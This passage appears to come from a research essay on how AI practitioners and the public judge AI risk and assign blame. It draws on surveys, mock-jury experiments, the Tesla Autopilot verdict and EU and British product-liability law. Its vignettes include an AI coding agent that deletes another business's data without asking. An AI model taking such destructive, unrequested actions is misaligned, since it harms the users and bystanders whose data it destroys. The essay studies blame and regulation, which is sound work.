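This is weak evidence that codes of ethics have no effect. With about 50 professionals per version and opinion evenly divided, a difference in a single case had to be at least about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a case about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular action, compared with 59% of those who didn't, a difference with a 95% interval from about −6 to 31 points. The comparison group had also just read about ethical standards,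 so the study compared the code with a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no significant effect.

In the Volkswagen-like case, 40% of the professionals said they would build the software that evades the test, compared with 19% of the students. Nineteen students but only one professional mentioned the real scandal afterwards, and none of those students would have built the software. Among the other students, 27% would have built it, so some of the gap may depend on who had the scandal in mind. The question was also about what respondents would do themselves, which can differ from what they think is permissible. Without a public sample, it is unclear whether 40% is unusually high.

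### Values and risks

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked AI practitioners and members of the US public what matters in the same AI systems, which predicted diseases, assessed loan applicants, matched advertisements to viewers and recommended films. They did not ask who is to blame when such a system fails. After removing people who failed more than one attention check, they had 140 practitioners and 516 respondents from a sample that matched the US population on several characteristics.

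When respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, 76% of the public picked safety. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Because everyone had to pick exactly five, picking fairness meant leaving out another value, so these choices alone don't show that practitioners care less about safety.

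But respondents also rated the importance of values separately, and practitioners again rated safety lower. After the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as gender, race and politics, the gap was small, at 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one step on a five-point question. When values conflicted, both groups preferred safety to autonomy and transparency, and privacy to performance.

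*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of 15 out of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments. The two groups' evaluations were close for AI that makes medical diagnoses and further apart for AI that decides legal cases.

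The difference in weight matters for safety standards because better information may not remove it. Two people can agree that a coding agent is moderately risky and very useful and still disagree about whether to release it. But the weights are hard to interpret. Brauner and colleagues inferred them from how each group's ratings varied together, and a respondent who likes AI in general may rate it favourably on every question.

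### Safeguards, regulation and consent

Practitioners and the public differ more on what developers and governments should do. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The survey covered AI systems that might have subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive or feel things from their own point of view. Each respondent saw seven of 14 statements about policy and risk. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public about AI more generally, including whether companies may train it on publicly available material without the copyright holders' consent.

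| Statement | Survey | Public agreeing | Practitioners agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | Dreksler and colleagues | 85% | 68% |
| Developers should never build AI with subjective experience | Dreksler and colleagues | 41% | 17% |
| Governments should regulate such AI now | Dreksler and colleagues | 66% | 41% |
| Companies may train on public data without consent | Loakman and Lin | 4% | 31% |
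| AI's present effect on society is negative | Loakman and Lin | 83% | 46% |

The public and practitioners differ by 25 percentage points on regulation (95% interval roughly 18 to 32) and by 27 points on consent (roughly 16 to 38). Still, majorities of both groups wanted safeguards, and majorities of both (90% of the public and 64% of practitioners) opposed training without consent.

The statement about safeguards didn't specify which harms they should prevent or who might suffer them. A researcher worried that AI systems might suffer and a member of the public worried that they might be dangerous could both agree with it. The survey is therefore some evidence of how cautious each group is, but little evidence of how much testing either would require for a coding agent.

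Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange website. Neither sample represents a wider population, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology, so the 4% is a poor estimate of public opinion.

A much larger survey suggests a smaller gap on consent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) covered the team's earlier results and reported that 25% of people working in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public and were even more likely to require the original creator's explicit permission. Yet at least half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners were academics. The surveys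 used different wordings and samples, and nobody has shown which difference matters most.

The London survey also found that AI researchers and the public disagree about who is responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). This question is the closest in these surveys to one about blame, but it concerns future duties rather than fault for a particular loss.

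### How practitioners talk about responsibility

Interviews give a better idea of how practitioners reason about responsibility. For *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 people who worked on predictive AI for health care in the United States. The researchers asked about benefits, harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so the interviewees who discussed it did so unprompted.

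Some practitioners accepted responsibility. One said that if a system wrongly flagged a patient, who then went through a distressing treatment, the culpability "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Another, a data scientist, described having to choose the threshold at which a program denies insurance claims because colleagues didn't understand it. The data scientist preferred to have claims paid.

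Others distanced themselves from the harm in one of eight ways. Four of these played down the risk:

- AI is no more harmful in health care than elsewhere.
- Health care without AI is worse.
- The benefits justify the risks.
- The problem affects other kinds of AI, but not mine.

The other four played down the interviewee's own role:

- The clinician makes the final decision.
- The harm comes from how other people use the product.
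- Preventing it is not my job.
- Regulation will prevent it.

Nichol and colleagues call these statements "moral disengagement", although they make no claim about the psychology behind them. Some of the statements may be correct. If doctors make more mistakes without the software, then health care is worse without AI. The German commission's requirement of a "positive balance of risks" rests on the same kind of comparison. Relying on the clinician is not unique to practitioners either. In the bank-lending experiments, ordinary respondents also gave an employee more responsibility when the employee's teammate was an AI. Practitioners may do this more than the public, but only a study of both groups could show it.

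Relying on other people is dangerous when they do the same, because nobody checks for errors if the engineer expects the clinician to catch them and the clinician trusts the software. Relying on regulation is also risky for people who don't know the rules. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023), a further analysis of the same interviews, found that interviewees generally showed little awareness of the laws that applied to their products.

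The interviews can't show how common each attitude is. Forty of the 76 people contacted agreed to take part, and the researchers chose them to cover a range of jobs and organisations rather than to represent the industry.

Practitioners' answers about responsibility may also depend on whether a survey tells them that engineers shape technology or that nobody can control it. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 US programmers to read a text that gave them either high or low responsibility for what technology does. Programmers in the high-responsibility group expressed stronger intentions to correct bias in AI. The effect appeared among people who were more comfortable with inequality between social groups, while the others had strong intentions whichever text they read. The experiment measured only intentions and had no public sample.

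### Knowledge, self-interest and selection

Practitioners may judge differently from the public because they know more. They may know how many faults another month of testing is likely to find, or how easily users learn to click through a warning. If this is the reason, the gap should shrink when the public learns the same facts.

The evidence for this is thin. AI literacy made no detectable difference among the public in the mine-train experiment. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, familiarity with machine learning didn't predict how important respondents considered any of the values, but familiarity with research on how people use products predicted higher ratings for several. This suggests the kind of knowledge may matter as much as the amount. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers' and the public's forecasts of when AI will have subjective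 experience, so a disagreement about timing can't explain why the two groups disagree about regulation. None of these studies measured what respondents knew about testing.

Self-interest could also explain the gap. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners have a potential conflict of interest over training data, because free access can speed up their work and help their careers, while many other people fear that AI will replace them. Tech Brew's figures are consistent with this, since people in the industry were more permissive than academics. But the gap between industry and public was small, and self-interest can equally shape the public's views, such as an illustrator's objection to unlicensed training.

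A third possibility is selection, meaning that people who go into AI may differ from everyone else before they learn about the technology or earn anything from it. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, 52% of practitioners were liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample. Women made up 40% of practitioners and 52% of the public sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%.

The contribution of such differences is fairly easy to estimate. Women rated safety 0.039 higher than men did on the 0-to-1 scale, and Black respondents rated it 0.052 higher than white respondents did. Their lower numbers among practitioners should therefore reduce the practitioners' average by about

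0.12 × 0.039 + 0.128 × 0.052 ≈ 0.011.

Adding this to the adjusted gap of 0.057 gives 0.068, so gender and race account for roughly a sixth of the total. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that they account for about 15% across all the values, and that politics explains about 27% of the groups' difference on fairness. Most of the gap is still unexplained. It could come from knowledge, self-interest or a kind of selection the survey didn't measure, such as enthusiasm for technology.

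Self-selection is another problem. Of the 175 practitioners Jakesch and colleagues recruited, 156 answered an open call on Twitter. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do. If so, practitioners in general give these values even less importance than the survey suggests.

The explanations can also overlap. An engineer whose bonus depends on an early release may sincerely come to believe that more tests would find very little. If researchers compared the engineer's beliefs with the public's, the difference would look like one of knowledge, although self-interest had produced it.

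### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could adapt a vignette already used with the public. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), an AI system rejects Taylor's application for a job as a junior software developer, and respondents judge the AI, its developers and its users. But practitioners might sympathise with Taylor as a fellow programmer, which would complicate a test of self-interest. The deletion case is better for this test because its main victim is a veterinary clinic.

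Suppose respondents read that the developer is about to release the agent, and say whether it should run another month of tests first. In the basic version, 70% of the public and 50% of practitioners say yes. The researchers then change one thing at a time. In one version, respondents also read a briefing on how many faults another month would probably find and how much it would cost, and must answer questions about the briefing correctly. Another version keeps the chance of failure, losses and costs the same, but concerns a company that makes control software for lifts, where practitioners have no obvious stake in how strict regulation is.

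The researchers also survey students before they choose a career, and again after two years of work. If one explanation accounted for most of the gap, the results might look like this:

| Explanation | What the researchers do | Public saying yes | Practitioners saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Provide the briefing | Falls from 70% to 55% | Stays at 50% |
| Self-interest | Change the agent to lift software | Stays at 70% | Rises from 50% to 65% |
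| Selection | Provide the briefing or change to lifts | Stays at 70% | Stays at 50% |

If selection explains the difference, the students who later go into AI should already be less demanding than the others in the first survey. If their answers change only after they start work, they may have learned something or gained a stake in lighter regulation, and the briefing and the lift case would help show which. McNamara and colleagues' results can't be used to distinguish selection from later change, because their students and professionals were different people of different ages.

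In the first two rows, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point change, researchers would need about 335 people in each of the four groups, which means about 670 practitioners for that comparison alone. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed fewer practitioners than that, and the London team surveyed far more.

If a developer's staff wrote the briefing, the public might demand less only because the text was persuasive, so people who disagree about testing should approve it together. The lift comparison also has a problem, because practitioners probably know less about lifts than about AI, so changing the industry changes their relevant knowledge as well as their stake. Giving every respondent in that comparison a briefing would reduce this problem.

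Researchers could also ask some practitioners to imagine being the clinic's client. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes a similar exercise, in which practitioners imagined being people affected by their designs, and suggests that it can make them more aware of the consequences for others. If imagining the client's position moved practitioners' answers towards the public's, they may have been overlooking it before. If their answers didn't change, they might have already considered the client and still thought the tests weren't worth the delay.

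### How much practitioners' judgments should count

An extension of Condorcet's jury theorem supports giving experts extra weight. If judges err independently and each is right with a known probability p, the most reliable vote gives each judge a weight proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A practitioner who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and a member of the public who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, so the practitioner's answer counts about four times as much. This weighting makes sense for predictions of how many databases an agent will destroy, because researchers can check them and estimate how often each person is right. Nobody can measure in the same way how often practitioners are right about whether losing 50 databases a year is tolerable. Practitioners also share training and employers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Philosophers' moral judgments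 were subject to order and framing effects despite their expertise, so there is little reason to expect that experience of building software would prevent these effects in practitioners.

It seems fair to give practitioners' judgments the same weight as other citizens'. The best argument for giving them less is that practitioners have a stake in the answer. Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude judges who stand to gain from a decision, which might exclude an engineer whose employer would pay for another month of tests. But the same condition would exclude the clinic's clients, so discounting only the practitioners would favour one side. It would also make little difference in a representative national survey, where practitioners are a small minority.

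Giving practitioners a separate role makes more sense than giving their judgments more or less weight than the public's. They can supply the estimates that go into the vignette, which outsiders should be able to check, and say how an engineer under pressure might get around a proposed rule.

Regulators also have reason to survey practitioners because practitioners will have to carry out the standard. Nichol and colleagues warn that regulation may have limited success if it depends on practitioners accepting responsibility and doesn't provide education and guidance. If many practitioners think that preventing harm is the user's job, a rule requiring companies to "take reasonable care" may change very little. A rule requiring a named engineer to test the agent on a copy of a customer's data leaves less room for misunderstanding. Surveys are useful for this purpose whether or not practitioners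 are right about their responsibilities.

A regulator can also use gaps between the groups to decide where to ask for reasons. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could require practitioners to justify choices that go against commonly held values. Before adopting a popular demand, a regulator could likewise ask practitioners what the public has overlooked. However, practitioners shouldn't decide which questions reach the public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that AI researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", whereas Bachmann and colleagues want the public to help decide whether to build a system at all.

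When majorities of both groups take the same side, weighting the groups differently doesn't change which side wins. For example, no weighting of Loakman and Lin's two groups produces a majority for training without consent. Weighting can change the result on immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, which 66% of the public and 41% of researchers supported. Combined support falls below half only if researchers receive more than 64% of the total weight. A regulator who rejected regulation on the basis of these answers would have to give a few hundred researchers nearly twice as much weight as the public.

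## Do answers about invented cases predict decisions with consequences?

The answers that practitioners and members of the public give in these surveys have no consequences, so no clinic loses its records and no developer pays. People may judge differently when somebody will suffer or pay, which is why Savulescu and colleagues want to keep only preferences that fit what people actually do.

A regulator who uses a survey to forecast complaints, boycotts or jury verdicts needs answers that predict behaviour. Prediction matters less to a regulator who treats the answers as evidence of what is right, because people can judge an invented case well and still act badly under pressure.

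### Five mice and a button

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, turned the trolley problem into an apparently real choice. In a laboratory, each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. When the time ran out, no mouse got a shock, and another experimenter explained the deception.

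Of the 192 students who made this choice in the laboratory, 16% left the five mice to be shocked. Another 83 students only read a description of the experiment, and 34% of them said they would do the same. The difference is 18 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 29), so the share who refused to act was about twice as high on paper. The written answers still predicted the majority choice, which was to redirect the shock (66% on paper and 84% in the laboratory). The comparison is imperfect because the 83 were the students left over after the researchers had filled the main group.

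The study also tested whether hypothetical answers predict what a particular person will do. All the students had read ten dilemmas and rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one victim to save more. Each extra point on this scale multiplied the odds of choosing to redirect the shock by 2.14 among students who read about the mice and by 1.35 among those who faced them. Only the first figure was statistically significant, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

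That conclusion was too strong. The psychologists Evans and Brandt tested whether the two figures differed and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point and added that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of this kind. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory group, which includes the 2.14 from the written version. Plunkett and Greene (2019) scored the ten dilemmas in another way and found a weak, borderline-significant link between the scores and the real decision, but they agreed that studying hypothetical judgments can't replace studying real decisions.

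It's also unclear how real the choice felt. On average, the students said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would follow, although most felt very uncomfortable. Excluding the 12 who were completely sure didn't change the results, but a typical participant still seems to have been unsure whether the mice were in danger.

### People, money and longer gaps

Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes a later experiment with human volunteers and real shocks. Hundreds of participants answered written dilemmas, then came to a laboratory two weeks later, where three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. The written answers predicted these choices, but the connection was "only very modest".

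The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. Many reversed their decision, and their first choice didn't predict their second. This differs from the fickleness in the kidney studies because somebody had already been hurt, and some participants wanted to spread the pain fairly. If a coding agent has already destroyed one customer's data, people may likewise judge the developer's next release in light of that loss. A survey using an ordinary vignette, which describes a single incident with no history, wouldn't detect this.

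Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new scenarios, the trolley ran over bags of money, each standing for another participant's $1 bonus, and one randomly chosen scenario counted for real. The earlier answers significantly predicted the new choices. However, the stakes were tiny, and about 80% of the participants came from the top and bottom quarters of a scale comparing their "dark" and "light" personality traits. Recruiting from the extremes can make a link look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample.

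Real choices don't always differ from hypothetical ones in the same direction. In the mouse experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, people were more likely to reduce the total harm when the choice was real. But in an earlier experiment they cite, *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people making real choices were more willing to harm others for profit. A regulator therefore can't correct a survey by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

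The review *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence that hypothetical answers predict behaviour "rather mixed". It partly blames studies that measured the answer, the behaviour or both only once. Noise in single measurements weakens any link between them, according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answer × reliability of the behaviour).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and each measurement has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.25. Unreliable measurement is a bigger problem for predicting individuals than for predicting averages, as in the survey of 100 uses of AI.

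### Punishing the person who used the machine

These experiments test what people would do themselves, but safety standards draw on how people judge others. Some critics of the mouse study pointed out that few people ever face a trolley problem, but most judge others who make hard choices. A closer test for AI is whether people who have lost money punish the person responsible.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real payments. Participants solved ten logic puzzles, knowing that the results would affect somebody's pay. They then chose whether to submit their own work or delegate the task, either to another participant or to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The outcome changed a third person's pay, and that person could then raise or cut the pay of whoever had made the choice.

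People treated the delegator significantly better when a machine rather than a human had failed, but when the outcome was good, it made no difference which had done the work. In the bank-lending vignettes of Nyilasy and colleagues, however, participants assigned an employee more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. The stakes may not explain this difference, because participants in the lending studies had to divide a fixed total of responsibility, whereas people who choose how much to punish can punish the delegator less without blaming anyone else more.

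### Two hundred mock jurors

An AI system isn't a legal person, so a jury dividing fault for a loss can't assign it a share and has to place that blame elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines who receives that blame, using 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Participants first learned three tests of legal fault: whether a careful party would have acted differently, whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, and whether the harm was foreseeable.

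Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all involving a loss of $100,000:

- A fan used AI and other software to clone an influencer's voice for fake kidnapping recordings. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid without calling her.
- A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-written diet plan, ignored its warning to see a doctor and fasted at the friend's suggestion. He ended up in hospital.
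- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The company trained the system on it, other users extracted long passages, and the publisher cancelled the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website on a server shared with an electronics shop. The agent deleted the shop's data without asking.

In the first phase, participants divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that the AI could not be legally at fault and divided the points among the other three. In the third, they divided the points among those three again after learning how the law would convert the points into money.

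About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in 40% of judgments about the novel and 37% about the deleted data, compared with 16% about the kidnapping scam and 10% about the diet. This pattern makes sense because the company's product had helped cause the harm only in the first two cases. Seeing a mind in everyday AI systems was at most weakly related to blaming the AI.

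Participants who blamed the AI had different views of its role. One assigned it 65% of the blame for the deleted data and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another assigned the AI 35% but said it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. If the public is similarly split, a survey that lets people blame the AI will understate what some of them expect from the company.

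### Where the AI's share went

One participant assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI could bear no fault, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. To decide how much of the AI's blame "leaked" to the victim and the user, Nguyen and colleagues used two reference points for what the shares would be without leakage.

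| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Reference 1: the deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Reference 2: the others keep their proportions | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second phase, as entered | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first reference adds the AI's 15 points to the deployer's 40. The second divides the three remaining shares by 0.85 so that they add up to 100. Compared with the first reference, the victim gained 15 points and the user gained 10, for a total leakage of 25. Compared with the second, the victim gained 13.2 and the user gained 3.8, for a total of about 17.

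The two totals differ because rescaling itself gives some of the AI's share to the victim and the user. They held 45 of the other 85 points, so they receive 45/85 of the AI's 15 points, or 7.9. The first measure counts these points as leakage, and the second treats them as the expected result of removing a party.

Two other participants started with the same four numbers. One then entered 10, 55 and 35, which shows no leakage on either measure. The other entered 12, 47 and 41, which shows leakage of 8 points on the first measure and none on the second.

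Of the judgments that gave the AI some fault, 73% (71 of 97) showed leakage by the first measure and 27% (26 of 95) by the second, which excludes two judgments that gave the AI all the fault. The first measure suits the view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. The second treats the AI like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts usually divide among the other defendants in proportion to their fault. Of all judgments, including those that gave the AI no fault, about 18% showed leakage by the first measure and 7% by the second.

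These shifts can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the author's compensation falls by his own share of the fault, each defendant pays only for its own share, and the user has no money. The author would receive $30,000 under the shares the participant entered, compared with $55,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share.

These figures may include some changes that aren't leakage, however. In the worked example, the deployer's share fell from 40 to 30, so the participant must have reconsidered the case as well as reassigning the AI's 15 points. No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Nguyen and colleagues showed people their earlier answers to prevent lapses of memory, but some would probably have changed their minds anyway.

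The experiment also supports the earlier finding that people agree more on direction than on amount. Participants had said whether each party helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. When these answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for random shuffling. The answers were therefore a good guide to who was more at fault, but not to the percentages a court would need.

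### Moving a verdict across a threshold

Under some American liability rules, a one-point difference in fault can greatly change what a victim recovers or a company owes. Under one rule, a victim with 49% of the fault recovers 51% of the loss, but a victim with 50% recovers nothing. Under another, a company with 51% of the fault may also have to pay the share of a co-defendant who can't, while a company with 50% pays only its own share. Two stricter rules set these thresholds at 1%. Jurors who know the rule might adjust their findings so that the victim gets paid.

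To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught one of these rules to about two-thirds of the participants and rules without a cliff to the others. An on-screen calculator then showed everyone how much money each division of fault would produce.

Participants rarely moved their answers across a threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) after learning a rule with a cliff, and nine of the ten moves favoured the victim. Participants who never learned of a cliff crossed the same thresholds in 3 of 131 judgments (2.3%). None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. With the four rules pooled, learning one made the final answer 3.9 percentage points more likely to favour the victim (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

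Crossings were rare partly because many participants started on the victim's side of the threshold or far from it. Only 137 of the 258 judgments were in the range the researchers had marked in advance as suitable for the test, and 8 of those (about 6%) crossed in the victim's favour. For the rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault, only 14 judgments were in range. The results make a large effect unlikely for the rules as a group, but they are weak evidence about this rule.

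The explanations are more troubling than the numbers. One participant raised the deployer's fault for the leaked novel from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though the case included no such detail. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and repeated the earlier reasons. Seven people, including two who had failed a comprehension check, explained a change that crossed the threshold. None mentioned the threshold, though one came close by writing that the deployer should be "fined at a higher rate". They may have been hiding their motive, or the rule may have prompted them to reconsider the facts honestly. In either case, a court reading only their reasons couldn't tell that the rule had affected their answers.

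Real juries may respond more strongly than survey participants to a rule that bars compensation for victims who are more than half at fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with such a rule were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim. States differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rule causes the difference. But it would make sense for jurors to care more about the cutoff when a real person could go uncompensated.

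### A real jury divides the fault

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. According to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a report from Electrek, the crash happened in April 2019, when the driver of a Model S with Autopilot on bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

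The jury held Tesla 33% responsible, presumably leaving 67% for the driver. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. If the $43 million was Tesla's share of the whole loss, each percentage point of fault accounted for about $1.3 million of compensatory damages.

Like the mock jurors in the second phase, these jurors had to divide fault between human and corporate parties. We can't tell from the verdict whether they would have given Autopilot itself a share, or which party received that share instead. A survey about fault can also leave out much of what a jury decides. Punitive damages made up 82% of the money in this verdict, and the mock jurors didn't decide on any.

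Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $172 million. Business groups argued that the award could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

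The parties still disagree about what caused the crash. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate say the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety, Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November, while the appeal was pending, that Tesla blamed the driver's recklessness, not a defect.

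### What mock jurors don't do

A vignette has to state as settled the kind of facts that the two sides in the Tesla case dispute. In the data-loss case, participants read that the company "could have easily built" a feature to ask before deleting files. At a trial, the company's engineers might deny this, and jurors would have to decide whom to believe. The mock jurors' answers show how people divide fault once the facts are settled, which is useful for writing a rule but much less so for predicting a verdict.

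The mock jurors also worked alone. In a jury room, another juror would probably have asked the participant who gave the deployer 51% where the promise of safety came from. Discussion might remove mistakes like this, or a confident juror might persuade the others to accept them. Even if a jury averaged its members' views, a survey couldn't predict a single verdict precisely. If individual views of a company's share have a standard deviation of 20 points, an eight-person jury's average will typically differ from the public's by about 7 points.

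The sample was also narrower than a jury pool. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up, some of them presumably because of the arithmetic and legal training at the start. Real juries include people who would have struggled with both.

Finally, the participants' decisions were not binding. Participants earned $10 whatever they decided, plus $1 for each explanation that ranked among the most persuasive, which may have encouraged them to focus more on their arguments than on choosing percentages carefully. Researchers could measure the effect of real consequences by adapting Feier and colleagues' method. Participants would earn a bonus for a task, and an AI tool used by somebody else would destroy part of their work. Other people would then judge whether the tool's user or a fund standing in for its developer should repay the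 loss. The researchers would randomly assign half of these judges to be told that their decision would be carried out, and the other half that it was hypothetical. About 390 judges in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in the share who make the fund pay.

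## How could a measured judgment enter a safety standard?

Under some legal rules, safety is already judged by what ordinary people may expect of a product, how well they drive or how much care they take. A survey result is most likely to affect a standard through rules like these, because a court or a minister has to decide what they require anyway.

### The safety a person is entitled to expect

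*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

What people are entitled to expect is different from what they actually expect. If coding agents keep deleting data and newspapers keep reporting it, most people will soon expect an agent to lose something occasionally. If actual expectations set the standard, each failure would then make the next one easier to excuse. Advertising could have the opposite effect. If it convinced customers that an agent never makes mistakes, every mistake would count as a defect.

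The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call in the text published by the Council of the European Union for an objective analysis of the safety that the public at large, rather than any particular person, is entitled to expect. They also say that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't lower the standard by disclosing the danger. An English court took a similar approach in a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some infected blood would get through, but the public did not, and the judge held that patients were entitled to expect uninfected blood.

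A survey of how often people think agents delete data by mistake therefore measures the wrong thing. It would be better to ask what people should be able to rely on, but the answers would still be opinions about what people are entitled to, and a court could reject them. The directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. Surveys are not on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a court could arguably take one into account.

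The defect test also concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. In the deletion case, whether the agent is defective doesn't depend on whether the developer ignored its test results or never tested. The test results still matter as evidence, because a court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. The software company's careless instruction wouldn't reduce what the developer owes to an injured outsider either. The clinic itself couldn't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and only for data that they don't use professionally. A pet owner could claim for family photographs that were on the same server.

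The 2022 proposal for the directive, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred only to the safety "which the public at large is entitled to expect". Under the final version, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety required by law. If a regulator writes a public judgment into a mandatory safety requirement, a product that breaks the requirement will therefore be defective regardless of what the public expects.

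The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its new act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports.

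Great Britain still uses a 1987 act under which courts judge a product by the safety that "persons generally are entitled to expect". The Law Commission's *Product liability* describes uncertainty about what courts should consider in applying this test. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), the commission provisionally proposed a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect in October 2026, and wants the law to cover software and AI systems. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the final report. If the new framework lists the evidence courts may use, it could settle whether surveys are relevant.

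### The careful and competent driver

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

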